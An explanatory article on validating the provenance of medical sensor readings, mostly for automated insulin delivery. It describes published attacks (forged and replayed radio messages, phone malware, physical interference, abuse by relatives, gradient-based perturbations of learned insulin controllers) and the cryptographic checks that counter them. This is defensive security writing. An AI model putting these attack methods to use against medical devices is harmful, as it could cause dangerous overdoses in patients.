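# Sensor provenance validation in autonomous medical AI

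## How a sensor reading reaches an automated medical decision

The provenance of a sensor reading is the record of which sensor produced it, when, on which patient, and what people or software did to it afterwards. Sensor provenance validation checks this record before a medical system acts on the reading. A reading passes if it comes from the expected sensor on the expected patient, is recent, and arrives unaltered. These checks matter most when no person sees the reading before the system acts. A nurse can repeat a measurement that looks odd, but an automated system does so only if its designers built in a test for odd readings.

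The main example is automated insulin delivery (AID). People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it in doses that are neither too small nor too large. An AID system does much of this work by connecting a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor with a thin probe under the skin, to a control algorithm and an insulin pump. These parts form a closed loop in which the sensor measures glucose, the algorithm calculates a dose, the pump delivers it, and later measurements show its effect. The parts can come from different makers. The twiist system, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025, combines a Deka pump, the Tidepool Loop algorithm and a FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensor, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

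### One glucose value, from tissue to dose

Suppose a wearer has just eaten. Their blood glucose is 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), within the usual target range of 70 to 180, and is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. The sensor's probe sits in interstitial fluid, the fluid between the cells, so its reading usually trails blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (Colobatiu, Mihaiu and colleagues, 2026). With a ten-minute lag, the reading is about 130 mg/dL, which is 20 too low even without tampering. The wearer can distort it further by lying on the sensor during sleep. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) lists this among several accidental faults, alongside deliberate attacks.

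The transducer then turns the chemical signal into an electrical one. In Medtronic and Dexcom sensors, an enzyme reacts with glucose and produces hydrogen peroxide. A voltage on the electrode breaks the peroxide down, which releases electrons, and the current rises with the amount of glucose. Other easily oxidised substances, including acetaminophen (paracetamol) and vitamin C, can disturb the measurement (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025, *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*). FreeStyle Libre sensors run at a lower voltage and largely avoid interference from acetaminophen, but not from vitamin C. Anyone who gives the wearer an interfering drug can therefore change the reading at this stage, usually without knowing it.

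The current is tiny, and an amplifier has to convert it into a voltage large enough to measure. Aviha and Slaughter (2026), in *Modern Potentiostat Architectures for Electrochemical Sensing*, give the relation as

V = −I × R

where I is the electrode current and R is the amplifier's feedback resistor. To take round figures, 10 nanoamperes and 10 megaohms give a tenth of a volt. An analog-to-digital converter then turns the voltage into a number. Until that moment the reading is only a voltage on a conductor, and there is nothing yet to which a cryptographic tag could attach. A person nearby with a source of sound, light or electromagnetic waves may be able to add to the signal, and the converter will digitise the sum.

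Firmware, the software built into the device, then cleans up the numbers. Manufacturers don't disclose the methods they use now, but *Estimating Plasma Glucose from Interstitial Glucose* reconstructs an early one from patents. Medtronic's CGMS Gold sampled the sensor's electrical current every ten seconds. Each minute, it dropped the highest and lowest of six samples and averaged the other four. Every five minutes, it dropped the highest and lowest of those averages and stored the mean of the remaining three, so each stored value used twelve of the thirty samples.

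Calibration comes next, and it can be simple. For one FreeStyle Libre sensor, *Real-time converter of intermittent-scanned glucose sensors to continuous glucose monitors* multiplies the raw signal by one fitted constant and subtracts another. A sensor output of "130" is therefore an estimate. Anyone who can alter the firmware or the two constants can shift every later reading, and no single reading would reveal the change.

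The transmitter now sends the number by radio, commonly Bluetooth Low Energy, and someone within range may try to intercept, replace or block it. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes the CamAPS FX system, in which an app on an Android phone takes readings from a Dexcom sensor, runs the algorithm and directs a pump from a third company, adjusting delivery every 8 to 12 minutes. Other systems run the algorithm in the pump. Using a phone adds a security risk because it also runs software unrelated to diabetes, and malicious software on the phone can access the reading after it has crossed the radio link safely.

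The algorithm calculates the dose from earlier readings and an estimate of the insulin still active in the body, as well as the current reading of 130. Current systems commonly adjust insulin every five minutes and predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*). Most use model predictive control, which predicts glucose with a model of the body and picks the dose that keeps the prediction closest to target. The MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative control, which sets the dose from the present gap to target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Under either method, a person who edits the glucose or insulin history, or registers a meal that nobody ate, can change the dose without changing the current reading.

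Finally, the pump receives the command and delivers insulin within preset limits on dose and rate. If the command travels by radio, it needs the same protection as the reading.

### How much happens without approval

An automated insulin delivery (AID) system that adjusts dosing every five minutes makes up to 288 dosing decisions a day, and nobody approves them individually. The system is still not fully automatic. Galeano and colleagues report that all current systems need the wearer to enter the carbohydrate content of meals, except the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which needs only the wearer's body weight at the start and a rough meal announcement.

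Developers are trying to remove the need for wearers to announce meals. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a consensus framework from October 2026 under which a "fully closed-loop" system must work without mandatory meal or activity announcements, and mentions neural-network systems already in phase 3 trials. A feasibility trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults suggests that it may keep glucose on target without meal announcements, according to Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*. This is good for wearers, but it makes sensor provenance more important, because a meal entry also gives the algorithm a second source of information about how glucose should be changing. Without that entry, the algorithm relies almost entirely on the sensor.

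Implanted defibrillators deliver a shock based on readings from their own electrodes, with no time for anyone to approve it. Other products leave the final step to a person. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* reports that the FDA has cleared MODI, a prescription app that automatically adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. MODI is made for people who inject their insulin, so someone still has to give each dose.

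### An agent that triages readings from home

The second case, Sentinel, is an AI agent that sorts readings by urgency and gives no treatment. AnsibleHealth, the US company that built it, monitors people with chronic diseases through blood pressure cuffs, pulse oximeters (which measure blood oxygen through the skin) and weight scales in their homes. Such monitoring produces more alerts than staff can read. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 21 tools for looking up patient records. For every reading, the agent retrieved the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medications, recent encounters and earlier vital signs, then chose what else to fetch. Finally, it assigned the reading one of four levels: emergency (staff contact the patient within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14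 days) or not an issue.

The test used 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three clinicians from a panel of six graded each reading, and their majority vote served as the standard. Sentinel labelled 23 of 24 emergencies as emergencies and rated 92 of the 104 emergency or urgent readings as at least urgent. It correctly rated 311 of 363 less serious readings as less than urgent. Fixed thresholds flagged 102 of the 104 serious readings but raised almost three times as many false alarms.

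These results are good, but the standard used to judge them is weak. The six clinicians agreed unanimously on only 42.8% of readings, and all six co-wrote the paper. The sample was also small, with only 24 emergencies. Because the agent worked offline, the study cannot show whether it improved patient outcomes.

Kim and colleagues describe human oversight as part of the design, and that is accurate for emergencies, where a person makes the decision. But the agent labeled 233 of the 500 readings "not an issue", which requires no action. In routine use a person might never look at those readings, so the agent is autonomous when it dismisses a reading.

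The study also did not test where readings came from. The agent received raw values, patient identifiers and metadata, but not the results of earlier quality filters. Its closest tool to a provenance check, a lookup of the patient's equipment, ran in 3 of 500 trials. In one case, the agent escalated a weight gain of 11.6 to 13.1 pounds in about two days as likely fluid retention. Two physicians who reviewed the case agreed with the escalation, and other signs also suggested fluid retention. However, a similar jump would appear if a heavier relative used the same scale.

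### Four properties that a reading can lose separately

Authenticity means that a reading came from the device identified as its source. According to Niu and Lam, Reverberi and Oswald showed in 2017 that an outsider could forge readings from the Dexcom G4, an older sensor whose radio protocol used no cryptography.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the reading since a stated point on its path. If a real sensor sends 130 and an attacker on the link adds 40, the receiver gets a false reading of 170 from a real source. The definition must include the stated point because a reading can be intact since it left the transmitter but have been affected by interference before that.

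Freshness means that the reading is recent, not an old one sent again. If someone records a true reading of 210 after lunch and replays it at three in the morning, the receiver gets a message that is authentic and unaltered but about twelve hours out of date. In 2018 Medtronic warned that someone could copy the radio signals from the remote control of a pump on the market and replay them to cause an unintended dose.

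An accurate reading is close to the patient's true state. A reading can be inaccurate even when it meets every other requirement. Matsuyama and colleagues treated a seven-year-old boy who received intravenous acetaminophen after an appendectomy. An hour after the first dose, his sensor reported a glucose level of 171 mg/dL, while a blood test gave 95. The staff had already switched his pump to manual mode, so it did not dose based on the false reading. Errors are far smaller in ordinary use, and *Beyond Diabetes* puts the average for current sensors at 7 to 9%.

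### Keys, tags and numbers used once

A few cryptographic tools can protect the first three of these properties. One is a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a message. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing a reading from 130 to 131 gives a completely different one. However, computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who changes the reading can compute a new hash to match.

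The sensor and the receiver both store a secret key, a long random number that nobody else should know. The sensor uses the key and the message to compute a short tag, the message authentication code (MAC), and sends it with the reading. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, either the message changed on the way or the sender did not have the key. Because both ends hold the same key, the receiver could also have made the tag, so an outsider who examines the record later cannot tell which of them did.

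A digital signature removes that doubt. The sensor signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Signatures require more computation, which matters in a small device that must run for ten days or more on its own battery.

An authentication tag alone does not stop an attacker from replaying an old message, because the old tag is still valid. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The receiver sends the sensor a fresh random number, and the sensor includes it in the message before computing the tag. A replayed message then contains the wrong number. A counter that rises with every message also works if the receiver refuses any count it has already seen. Encryption, which hides the content of a message, does not prevent replays, because an attacker can replay a message without being able to read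 it.

The boy's reading of 171 would have passed every one of these tests.

### Who might falsify a reading

The relevant attackers here feed false inputs to a system in use, unlike those who corrupt the model beforehand by poisoning its training data.

An attacker can target the radio link without touching the devices. In early experiments, researchers intercepted unencrypted pump traffic from at least 20 metres away, and two early-generation products had so little protection that researchers could reconstruct their wireless protocols in full. Newer products encrypt and authenticate their messages. A message authentication code (MAC) with a nonce protects the link against forgery, alteration and replay as long as the key stays secret, but it cannot prevent jamming.

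That protection does not stop malware on the phone or on the gateway that forwards readings to a clinic. The malware can change the reading after the phone has verified the tag, and it may be able to use the phone's key. If the sensor signed each reading and the pump checked the signature, the pump would detect a change made in between. But if the phone also calculates the dose, the malware can falsify the dose without changing the reading. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, add that malware can reach the sensor itself through a routine software update. They conclude that securing the communication between the two ends cannot protect a patient once either end is compromised.

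An attacker near the sensor with a signal source can interfere even earlier, before the reading is digitized, so every authentication tag computed afterwards is still valid. This attacker has to be close to the sensor but may not need to know the keys or the software. Niu and Lam cite a 2016 experiment in which Park and colleagues blinded a sensor with infrared light, causing a device to deliver up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid.

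The remaining attacker is the wearer, or someone with everyday access to the wearer, and security research has mostly overlooked both. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar, 2026) describes partners, relatives and carers who attack through a device's ordinary controls. They may own the account or have forced the patient to reveal the password, and many of the apps and handsets that control medical devices have no password, because one could delay urgent care. The paper cites a case reported in the UK media in which a person assaulted a partner by remotely overdosing them through a connected insulin pump.

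Patients may want to falsify their own sensor data. Ngabonziza and colleagues point to conditions such as addiction, obesity and type 2 diabetes, where the data reflect on the patient's behaviour and the patient may want them to look better. A patient can do this by having someone else wear the sensor. The device is then genuine, the message is intact and recent, and the measurement is correct, but it comes from the wrong person. Other patients interfere with their sensors without intending to deceive anyone. Through the open-source project Nightscout, patients broke into their own Dexcom sensors so that they could follow their glucose remotely on a phone. A check that blocked every unapproved device would block these patients too.

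## What false readings do to automated treatment

Whoever falsifies a glucose reading, the patient comes to harm through the dose that follows, and a short sum shows how large that harm could be. The usual formula for a correction dose, the extra insulin that brings high glucose back to target, is

correction dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity

where sensitivity is the drop in glucose that one unit of insulin causes in this patient. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and the sensitivity is 50 mg/dL per unit. With a true glucose of 140, the right dose is (140 − 110) / 50 = 0.6 units. If an attacker changes the reading to 220, the system gives (220 − 110) / 50 = 2.2 units instead. That is enough to lower glucose by 110 mg/dL, which would take the patient from 140 towards 30. The usual target range starts at 70, and at 30 a person can have a seizure or lose consciousness.

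The patient's own numbers matter less here than one might expect. Write G for the true glucose, T for the target and b for the amount the attacker adds. The false dose lowers glucose by G + b − T, so the patient ends up at

G − (G + b − T) = T − b

The patient's final glucose doesn't depend on their true starting glucose or their insulin sensitivity, so an attacker doesn't need to know much about the patient. Adding 40 to the reading brings the patient's glucose down to 70, and adding 80 brings it down to 30, whether they started at 140 or 200.

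This calculation is pessimistic because it treats the dose as a single event. Insulin works over several hours, and an AID system recalculates every few minutes. If only one reading was false, the next true one leads the algorithm, which also accounts for the insulin already given, to cut or suspend background insulin. The MiniMed 780G suspends delivery whenever the reading drops below a set threshold. Suspension can't remove the surplus 1.6 units, but it reduces the amount of other insulin acting with them. The liver also releases stored glucose as the level falls, although type 1 diabetes often weakens this response. A wearer who feels shaky can also eat something.

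Much of this protection disappears if the false readings continue. With 80 added to every reading, a true glucose of 30 appears as 110, which is on target, and the suspension never starts. Niu and Lam point out that an attacker can keep alarms silent in the same way. The pump's dose limits don't help either, because 2.2 units is an ordinary dose and a large meal can require 6. Niu and Lam also describe a theoretical attack, proposed by Levy-Loboda and colleagues in 2022, that tailors doses to harm a particular patient at a particular time while staying within limits meant for everyone.

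An attacker can also make readings too low. The system then withholds insulin, blood glucose rises, and if this goes on long enough, the patient can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

### A commercial sensor and a simulated patient

It would be unethical to run this experiment on a person, so Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, used a real sensor and a simulated patient. Their simulator, adapted from the UVA/Padova model that developers use to test dosing algorithms, calculated the patient's glucose once a minute. Two pumps matched that value by mixing a glucose solution with a salt solution resembling interstitial fluid. The mixture flowed past the probe of a commercial continuous glucose monitor, which sent its readings through a smartphone to OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm. The simulator then used the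 OpenAPS dose to calculate the next minute's glucose. The sensor responded about 2.4 minutes after each change in the programmed concentration, well within the delays that automated insulin delivery systems already tolerate.

The virtual adult patient ate one 60-gram meal in a scenario the researchers ran three times. Without interference, the readings differed from the patient's true glucose by 3.6% on average. For the attack, a phone app the researchers had written replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones during a set window. This raised the average error to 18.8%, again over three runs. OpenAPS then recommended more insulin, with a spike about 100 minutes into the simulation, although the patient did not need it.

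The app's attack lapsed now and then, and each time a real reading came through that matched the glucose in the flow cell. So the sensor was measuring correctly the whole time, and the attack falsified the readings after measurement. Sensors of this kind normally shut down when readings change abnormally fast, but this one raised no fault and kept running despite the jumps between true and false values. Bird and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

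Average error is a poor guide to danger here because it spreads a large error over a whole run, while the dosing algorithm reacts to the error at the moment it happens. Bird and colleagues treat an average error below 20% as clinically acceptable and use that criterion to show that their rig works. The sensor under attack had an average error of 18.8%, so it would also have met the criterion.

The experiment was limited to one virtual adult and one meal. The pump was also simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether a real pump's safeguards would have intervened. Most commercial systems don't use OpenAPS, though in a separate test with a 75-gram meal it kept glucose in range 87.2% of the time, close to the 88.8% achieved by the simulator's built-in controller. Bird and colleagues write that an undetected attack could become life-threatening, which is a fair inference from the extra insulin.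 But they showed only that someone can overwrite the readings of a sensor on the market and that a working dosing algorithm will act on the false readings.

### Attacks on models that learn from data

OpenAPS follows equations that its developers wrote. Other researchers have attacked models that work out the relationship between readings and treatment from data.

RL4BG is a glucose controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries many doses on simulated patients and adjusts itself towards the ones that score well. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) built it and tested it on 30 simulated patients over more than 2.1 million hours. With no falsified readings, it cut the median score for glucose-related risk from 8.34 to 4.24 compared with standard control algorithms, and total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6.

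In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) simulated two kinds of sensor malfunction that a fault or an attacker could cause, an extreme failure and a subtler, longer-lasting one. Niu and Lam's review reports that a false reading of 400 mg/dL, the sensor's maximum, caused dangerously low glucose at rates above 40% within a few hours. It also reports that shifting readings up or down by about 1 mg/dL did disproportionate harm over time. The attacker needs to read or estimate the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The 2024 paper concluded that RL-based controllers "may be vulnerable". The updated version, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, 2026), states this conclusion without the word "may".

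The second result is more interesting than the first, because a false reading of 400 mg/dL would lead almost any controller that relied on it to give the wrong dose. With that reading, the formula at the start of this section would give 5.8 units to a patient who needed 0.6. But a shift of 1 mg/dL would change the formula's dose by only 0.02 units. If a shift that small can harm patients, the weakness is in the learned controller.

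Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, attacked a model that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. An app can use these predictions to recommend insulin. The models in commercial apps are confidential, so the researchers used a published neural network instead. They tested it on eight weeks of recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The attacker could change only the continuous glucose monitor (CGM) readings and did not know the model's structure or weights, but could see the other inputs on the patient's phone, such as insulin doses and carbohydrates. The attacker tried to make the model predict high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low.

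The attack usually worked, but its success rate varied by patient. When glucose was normal and the attacker imitated fasting conditions, the rate ranged from 67.4% to 100%. When glucose was low and the attacker imitated the period after a meal, it ranged from 28.0% to 100%. The researchers suspect that some patients' richer histories produced more robust models, but they didn't test this.

The false readings had to exceed 125 mg/dL in the fasting case and 180 in the after-meal case, so a patient at 70 would have had at least 55 or 110 added. The simple correction formula would also have failed on readings like that. The 28% is surprising because it means that, for one patient, the model mostly resisted readings that were off by 100 or more. The experiment ran entirely on stored data. Elnawawy and colleagues relied on published reports of Bluetooth exploits to cover how false readings would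 get into the app, and did not carry out that step on a device.

*Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), which tests attacks on the same model with the same family of data, describes a system in which the patient approves each recommended dose before the pump delivers it. The patient could notice a dose that makes no sense, but a patient who looks at the same false reading will probably find the dose reasonable.

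*ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes small changes to the inputs of a small neural network for an artificial pancreas. The network has 74 inputs, made up of 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values taken five minutes apart over about three hours. Two other networks learned the highest and lowest safe outputs and would catch anything outside that range. The attacker had to know the network's design and all its weights, and be able to change its inputs. The attack looked for the smallest input change that would raise the output by a chosen amount without crossing the upper limit.

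Each layer of this network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. This is simple enough for a standard optimisation program to search the whole network exactly. If the program finds no solution, no attack of that kind exists, so a manufacturer could use the same method to check a network before selling it.

Changing one input by up to 5 reached the target range in none of the 74 attempts. Changing two inputs worked for 13 of 2,701 pairs, and only for the smallest increase, from a correct value of 204 to between 210 and 215. Changing all 74 inputs always worked. The researchers then tried 201 moments in the data and counted any increase of at least 10 as a success. Changing one input by up to 20 succeeded in 293 of 14,874 attempts, and changing two by up to 5 succeeded in 2,369 of 542,901.

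Those rates, about 2% and 0.4%, make the network look safer than it is. An attacker needs only one pair that works, and there were about 12 for each moment on average. The paper gives only totals, so the successes may cluster in a few moments. Many of the inputs are old readings or insulin records already stored in the system, and an attacker on the sensor's radio link could not change them.

A more basic problem is that the paper's units don't make sense. It gives blood glucose as 0 to 0.3 mg/dL, which no living person has, and insulin as 100 to 300. It also reports the insulin dose in mg/dL, a unit of concentration. The two ranges look swapped, and the network may have been predicting glucose rather than choosing a dose. Niu and Lam describe the result both ways. If the output was glucose, a shift of 10 to 20 mg/dL would change the correction dose in the opening example by 0.2 to 0.4 units.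 That error is modest unless the attacker repeats it for hours. Kashyap and colleagues warn of this case, in which many small overdoses add up to a lethal one.

### Why a learned model can overreact

With a fixed rule, anyone can work out in advance how much a false reading will change the dose. In the correction formula, each extra 1 mg/dL adds 0.02 units. Rules that use trends react more strongly, but still predictably. Suppose a rule draws a straight line through the last two readings, taken five minutes apart, and extends it 30 minutes ahead. Raising the newest reading by 1 mg/dL raises the forecast by 7 mg/dL, because the starting point moves up by 1 and the false slope adds another 6. At 50 mg/dL per unit, the dose goes up by 0.14 units. A designer can calculate this effect from the formula and limit it.

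How strongly a neural network reacts to one input depends on the values of all the others, and training checks its behaviour only on inputs that resemble the training data. A physiologically plausible pattern of readings can still be one that training barely covered, and a small change in one reading may then change the output sharply.

Having many inputs makes this worse. As an illustration, a model might use 37 past glucose values, where a 1 mg/dL increase in any one of them raises or lowers the dose by 0.02 units. Ordinary sensor noise is random, so most of its effects cancel out. An attacker who knows the direction of each effect can raise the inputs that increase the dose and lower the ones that reduce it. Changing each reading by 1 mg/dL then adds 37 × 0.02 = 0.74 units, which is more than the whole correct dose in the opening example, and the altered readings would look like slight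 jitter on a graph.

A common way to compute such a change is the fast gradient sign method:

change to each input = ε × sign(slope of the model's error for that input)

Here ε is a small number that limits the size of the change. The sign determines whether the attacker moves the input up or down. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) compares the effects of this method and random noise on learned safety monitors, the models meant to detect when treatment is going wrong. The simplest form of the method needs full access to the model. Without that access, an attacker can collect examples of the model's inputs and outputs, train a substitute on them, and compute a change for the substitute that may also work on the original.

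Learned controllers are still usable, since a designer can put a fixed limit around one. *GlucOS* (2024) tested such a limit on three virtual patients with an algorithm designed to give ten times the insulin they needed. Their glucose still stayed in range more than 70% of the time on average. In normal use, a learned algorithm inside the limit still did better than the simpler backup model on its own, keeping patients in range 86.84% of the time compared with 82.48%. But the overdose test didn't falsify the readings, and a limit that depends on a false reading can be wrong in the same direction as the dose.

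Most of these attacks also concern machine-learning insulin systems, which are only starting to reach patients. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* reports that no AID system on the market used machine learning as of June 2025, although some apps that recommend insulin doses did. It forecasts that some AID systems will use machine learning in their predictive algorithms in the near future.

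### The record in patients

The published record contains no confirmed case of someone falsifying a patient's glucose readings to cause harm. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system. Niu and Lam searched the literature up to February 2025 and listed 16 documented attacks on automated insulin delivery systems, of which eleven are experiments and three are theoretical. The other two are labelled "real-world", but they are Medtronic's notices about weaknesses in its own products (a 2018 warning and a recall), and neither entry describes an injured patient. Bird and colleagues argued in 2026 that the risks "are not hypothetical", citing security research and public advisories about products with weak radio protocols.

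Claims about other devices need the same care. Elnawawy and colleagues say that pacemakers have been breached, but the news report they cite is about a recall of 500,000 pacemakers over the risk of hacking. They also mention that former US vice president Dick Cheney had the wireless function of his implanted heart device switched off for fear of an attack. This shows how seriously some people took the threat, but it isn't evidence that an attack occurred.

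The closest thing to a malicious case is the insulin-pump assault reported in the UK, where the attacker did not need to falsify a reading. This suggests that the attacks in this section may be unlikely, since someone who wants to hurt a patient they live with has easier options. The attacks require someone to get onto the patient's phone, come within radio range or obtain a model's weights, and Kashyap and colleagues concede that the weights of safety-critical systems are hard to get.

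Still, the lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack of this kind might go unrecorded. People with type 1 diabetes have low glucose fairly often without an attack. After an attack, the device's log would show a high reading followed by a dose that fitted it, and in the experiment by Bird and colleagues the sensor had no fault to report. According to Niu and Lam, user manuals leave patients to do most of the monitoring and securing of the device, which they can't do while asleep. To tell an attack from an ordinary episode of low glucose, an investigator would need an independent blood test from around the time of the reading, or a record showing where the reading came from.

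Accidental false readings are common and well documented. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* cites a study of adverse events reported to the FDA for devices using machine learning, in which over 80% involved missing or wrong data at the point of collection. Reports link one recalled line of faulty glucose sensors to seven deaths, with no attacker involved. For a wearer today, a false reading is far more likely to come from a faulty sensor than from an attacker. The dosing algorithm will treat both the same way unless something checks the reading first.

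## Authenticating readings on the way from sensor to controller

The radio link is the first place a cryptographic check can stop a false reading. The sensor tags each reading with a message authentication code (MAC), and the controller rejects any reading whose tag is wrong. Both devices need a shared secret key beforehand, so the protection begins when the wearer pairs a new sensor with a phone or pump.

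Many modern devices create the key through key agreement, which gives two devices the same secret even if someone is listening. In the original version, both know a prime number p and a base g. The sensor picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ divided by p. The phone does the same with its own secret number b. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by p again, and both get the same remainder. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 7 and b = 3, the sensor sends 17, the phone sends 10, and both arrive at 14. Primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, so a listener can't recover the secret numbers in any useful time. Small devices usually run the same scheme on elliptic curves, which allow shorter numbers.

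Key agreement protects against eavesdroppers, but it doesn't establish which device is at the other end. An attacker in the middle can agree on one key with the sensor and another with the phone, then change every reading and attach a valid tag. To prevent this, pairing has to use something the attacker lacks, such as a code printed on the sensor that the wearer types into the phone.

### One message and four attacks

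Suppose the devices have paired safely, and at 14:05 the sensor sends this message:

identity S-41, counter 1,042, time 14:05, value 130

tag = MAC(key, identity, counter, time, value)

The tag has to cover all four fields. If it covered only the value, an attacker could put a new counter and time on an old reading. The receiver then runs its checks in order:

1. It looks up the identity and finds the key for that sensor.
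2. It recomputes the tag and compares it with the one in the message.
3. It checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted.
4. It compares the time with its own clock and rejects anything older than, say, six minutes.

The receiver has to verify a message's tag before it stores the message's counter. Otherwise an attacker could send a message with an invalid tag and the counter 999,999, and the receiver would then reject the sensor's real readings because their counters would be lower.

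If an attacker changes 130 to 220, the recomputed tag no longer matches, and the message fails at step 2. A forged device fails at step 1 if it uses an identity the receiver has no record of. If it copies S-41's identity, it passes the lookup but fails at step 2, because it can't compute the tag without the key.

A replayed message passes more checks before it fails. With one reading every five minutes, yesterday's message from 14:05 has a counter of 754. Its identity is right and its tag is valid, but the counter makes it fail at step 3.

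Delayed messages are the hardest case. Suppose an attacker blocks message 1,042 and everything after it, keeps copies, and releases them an hour later in the original order. The receiver has never accepted a counter that high, so the messages pass the first three checks. Only checking the time can reveal the delay. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL a minute throughout, each reading is 120 mg/dL too high when it arrives.

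That last check depends on the receiver's clock being right. A phone gets the time from the network or from its settings, and an attacker who turns the clock back an hour makes the old readings look current. The sensor's clock matters less, since an error of 50 parts per million adds up to only 43 seconds in ten days. The receiver needs a clock that neither the phone's settings nor the network can change.

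The alternative is a challenge, in which the controller sends a fresh nonce and accepts the sensor's tagged answer only within, say, ten seconds. The controller only has to measure those ten seconds, so the two devices' clocks don't need to agree. But the sensor has to use energy listening for challenges, and a sensor that only broadcasts can't answer them. A valid answer also proves only that the sensor built the message recently, and faulty firmware could still put an old measurement in it.

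An attacker without the key can also guess the tag. A tag of t bits has 2ᵗ possible values, so one guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Bluetooth Low Energy uses 32-bit tags on encrypted links, which gives each guess about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance. That is ample protection if the receiver limits failed attempts. Without a limit, an attacker who sends 1,000 guesses a second throughout a sensor's ten-day life has about an 18% chance of getting one accepted. A 64-bit tag adds four bytes and reduces that chance to about 1 in 21 billion.

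### How older links failed

Several early products had no such protection. In *Hijacking an insulin pump*, Li, Raghunathan and Jha (2011) used public information and off-the-shelf equipment to eavesdrop on a popular glucose monitoring and insulin delivery system and to impersonate its parts. *Enhancing the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical Devices*, a poster from the same group (Zhang, Li and colleagues), lists sending outdated data and arbitrary glucose values among the attacks. Marín Fàbregas, Singelée and colleagues (2016) found no standard cryptography in a widely used insulin pump, which left it open to replay and forgery.

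In *Breaking (and Fixing) a Widely Used Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2017), Reverberi and Oswald forged Dexcom G4 readings and then presented a replacement protocol. According to Niu and Lam, the protocol encrypts and authenticates messages with AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. It also switches radio channels at random to evade simple jamming, though a more powerful jammer can still block it.

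The best-known product warnings involve Medtronic and concern commands to pumps more than glucose readings. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory *Medtronic MiniMed MMT-500/MMT-503 Remote Controllers (Update A)* (2018) describes the replay weakness in the company's remote controls. The attack works only if the user has switched on two options, both off by default. The pump also alerts the user, who can stop the dose. In 2018 Medtronic notified only users whose pumps were under warranty. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Recall* (2021) extended the notice to everyone who might still own a remote, told them to stop using it, and reported no known injuries. The recall covered 31,310 remotes, according to MedTech Dive.

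The 2019 recall covered the pumps themselves. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that a stranger nearby could connect to certain models and change their settings. The agency knew of no patient harm. The American Hospital Association (2019) gave an estimate of 4,000 affected US patients. Pumps can stay in use for many years, but Medtronic couldn't update these models to add protection, so the only remedy was to replace them.

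### What current products use

Current products do much better, but their makers publish little about how. Niu and Lam's 2025 review lists the stated security measures of five AID systems. Tandem's Control-IQ has device authentication, message encryption and message validation, and Omnipod 5 has a similar set. The DBLG1 system uses encryption, a "secured Bluetooth protocol" and a dedicated handset. For CamAPS FX, the review lists encryption and measures that hide the patient's identity. Medtronic discloses no details for the MiniMed 780G. None of the five entries includes a Bluetooth pairing mode.

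That is a serious omission because the modes differ greatly. In "Just Works" pairing, the devices agree on a key without checking each other's identity, so an attacker in the middle can read and change everything. In passkey entry, the user types a code. In numeric comparison, the user confirms that both devices show the same number, so a sensor with no screen can't use it. Out-of-band pairing sends the secret by another route, such as a short-range chip that the user taps with a phone.

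The devices also negotiate the strength of the key, from 7 to 16 bytes (Sacchetti and Antonioli, 2026, *BLERP*). A 7-byte key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, which a computer testing a billion a second would get through in about 2.3 years. A 16-byte key has 2¹²⁸, too many to test. *BLERP* also examines what happens when devices pair a second time. An attacker posing as a trusted device may be able to trick the other one into pairing again, so a safe first pairing doesn't rule out a later attack.

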